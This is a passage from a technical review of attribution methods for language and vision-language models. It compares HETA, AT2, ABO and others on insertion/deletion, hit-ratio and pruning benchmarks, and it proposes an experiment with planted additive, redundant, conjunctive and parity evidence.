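Yuan, Wang and colleagues ran HETA's released code on an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They scored image patches and prompt words together, then used insertion and deletion curves to measure the effect on the model's whole response. The table shows their results, which we averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
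|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| Attention rollout | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 |

HETA clearly beat ReAGent, but on all six benchmarks it did worse than AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network. When Yuan, Wang and colleagues, who developed VTRACE, ranked only image patches, HETA also did worse than attention rollout on every benchmark.

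HETA was designed for text and may work poorly on image patches. Responses with long written reasoning also favour methods that trace influence through intermediate steps, which HETA doesn't do. But the curves are ordinary and the testers had no stake in HETA, so the result is a useful check on the much larger lead in the original paper. It is more consistent with the narrow difference in AOPC than with that lead.

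### One message in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented a test that doesn't need anyone to label the important tokens. They hid a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long irrelevant text and, at the end, asked the model for the password. The names are invented, so the model can't know the answer from training. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed the hit ratio, the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden message and the question.

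Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing methods, and all of them got worse as the text got longer. The table gives hit ratios in percent for six of them. "Uniform" gives every token the same score, and ABO (attention bias optimization) is their new method. It learns how much extra attention to give each token to make the answer more likely, with a penalty that keeps the total extra attention small.

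| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2 7B, 4,000 | Mistral 7B, 1,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Input × gradient | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

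Zhang and colleagues call this a collapse, since more than 90% of the score goes to irrelevant text in the longest prompts. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up scores over a passage, but part of the decline occurs because small errors add up over more tokens. On Mistral, the average relevant token's AT2 score was 3.3 times that of an irrelevant token at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times at 10,000 (calculated here). AT2 separated the two groups better in the longer prompt, so ranking tokens by score could still be useful where the hit ratio is low.

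The hit ratio can't detect errors about joint effects. The question and the message form a conjunction, because the model needs both to produce the password, but a method would still get 100% if it assigned its whole score to the system prompt. The test also has no redundancy to detect, because it has only one message.

The pruning test removes more tokens at once. It deletes the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and counts how many questions a 14-billion-parameter model still answers correctly. With 95% of the tokens deleted, the model's accuracy was 51.2% using ABO's scores, 36.2% using AT2's and 10.1% using gradient norm's. If a method gave a score of zero to both copies of a repeated fact, the test would delete both and the model would lose the answer. Redundancy can therefore affect these results, but the test doesn't measure how often it does.

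Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts with three contradictory passwords and found that the models favoured the first. Giving all three messages the same password would turn this into a test of redundancy.

### A test that would settle the question

An experiment could determine whether curvature captures interactions by planting evidence whose joint effect is known. Each prompt would have 20 sentences about invented people and places, so that the model has no copy of the facts in its weights. There would be four types of prompt:

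- **Additive:** two sentences each make the answer somewhat more likely, independently of each other.
- **Redundant:** two sentences state the same fact in different words.
- **Conjunctive:** the answer requires two facts together.
- **Parity:** two changes cancel out, like the two switch presses.

Before scoring anything, the researchers would run each prompt with both planted sentences, with each one removed, and with both removed. They would keep only the prompts on which the model shows the intended pattern and report how many they discarded. They need this check because a model may solve a prompt in an unexpected way, such as guessing the answer from only one of the two facts.

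Each method would then get the same amount of computation. A budget of 211 forward passes covers one run on the full prompt, one with each sentence removed, and one with each pair of sentences removed. ProxySPEX could work with 173 runs. HETA could score whole sentences with 21 runs for the KL term and 20 Hessian products, which together take about as long as 140 forward passes. The comparison should include HETA with own-block curvature, with whole-row curvature and with no curvature, along with ContextCite, log-probability drops and signed Hessian estimates for pairs.

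Each method would have to predict how much the log-probability drops when a set of three to six sentences is removed. No method would have used these sets before, and half of them would contain both planted sentences. The researchers could fit one scaling factor per method on separate prompts, so that HETA wouldn't do worse merely because its scores are small. They would report both the average error and the rank correlation for each type of prompt.

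The most informative comparison is between HETA with and without curvature. If curvature captures interactions, it should reduce the error more on redundant, conjunctive and parity prompts than on additive ones. An equal improvement on all four types would mean curvature helps for some other reason, such as reducing noise in the ranking. Based on the earlier calculations, own-block curvature should barely reduce the error on redundant prompts, and whole-row curvature should fail to distinguish them from conjunctive ones.

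With 500 prompts of each type and 200 held-out removals per prompt, the measurements would require 400,000 forward passes. For GPT-J and prompts of about 300 tokens, these would take roughly 80 minutes at the peak speed of one A100 processor, or several hours in practice.
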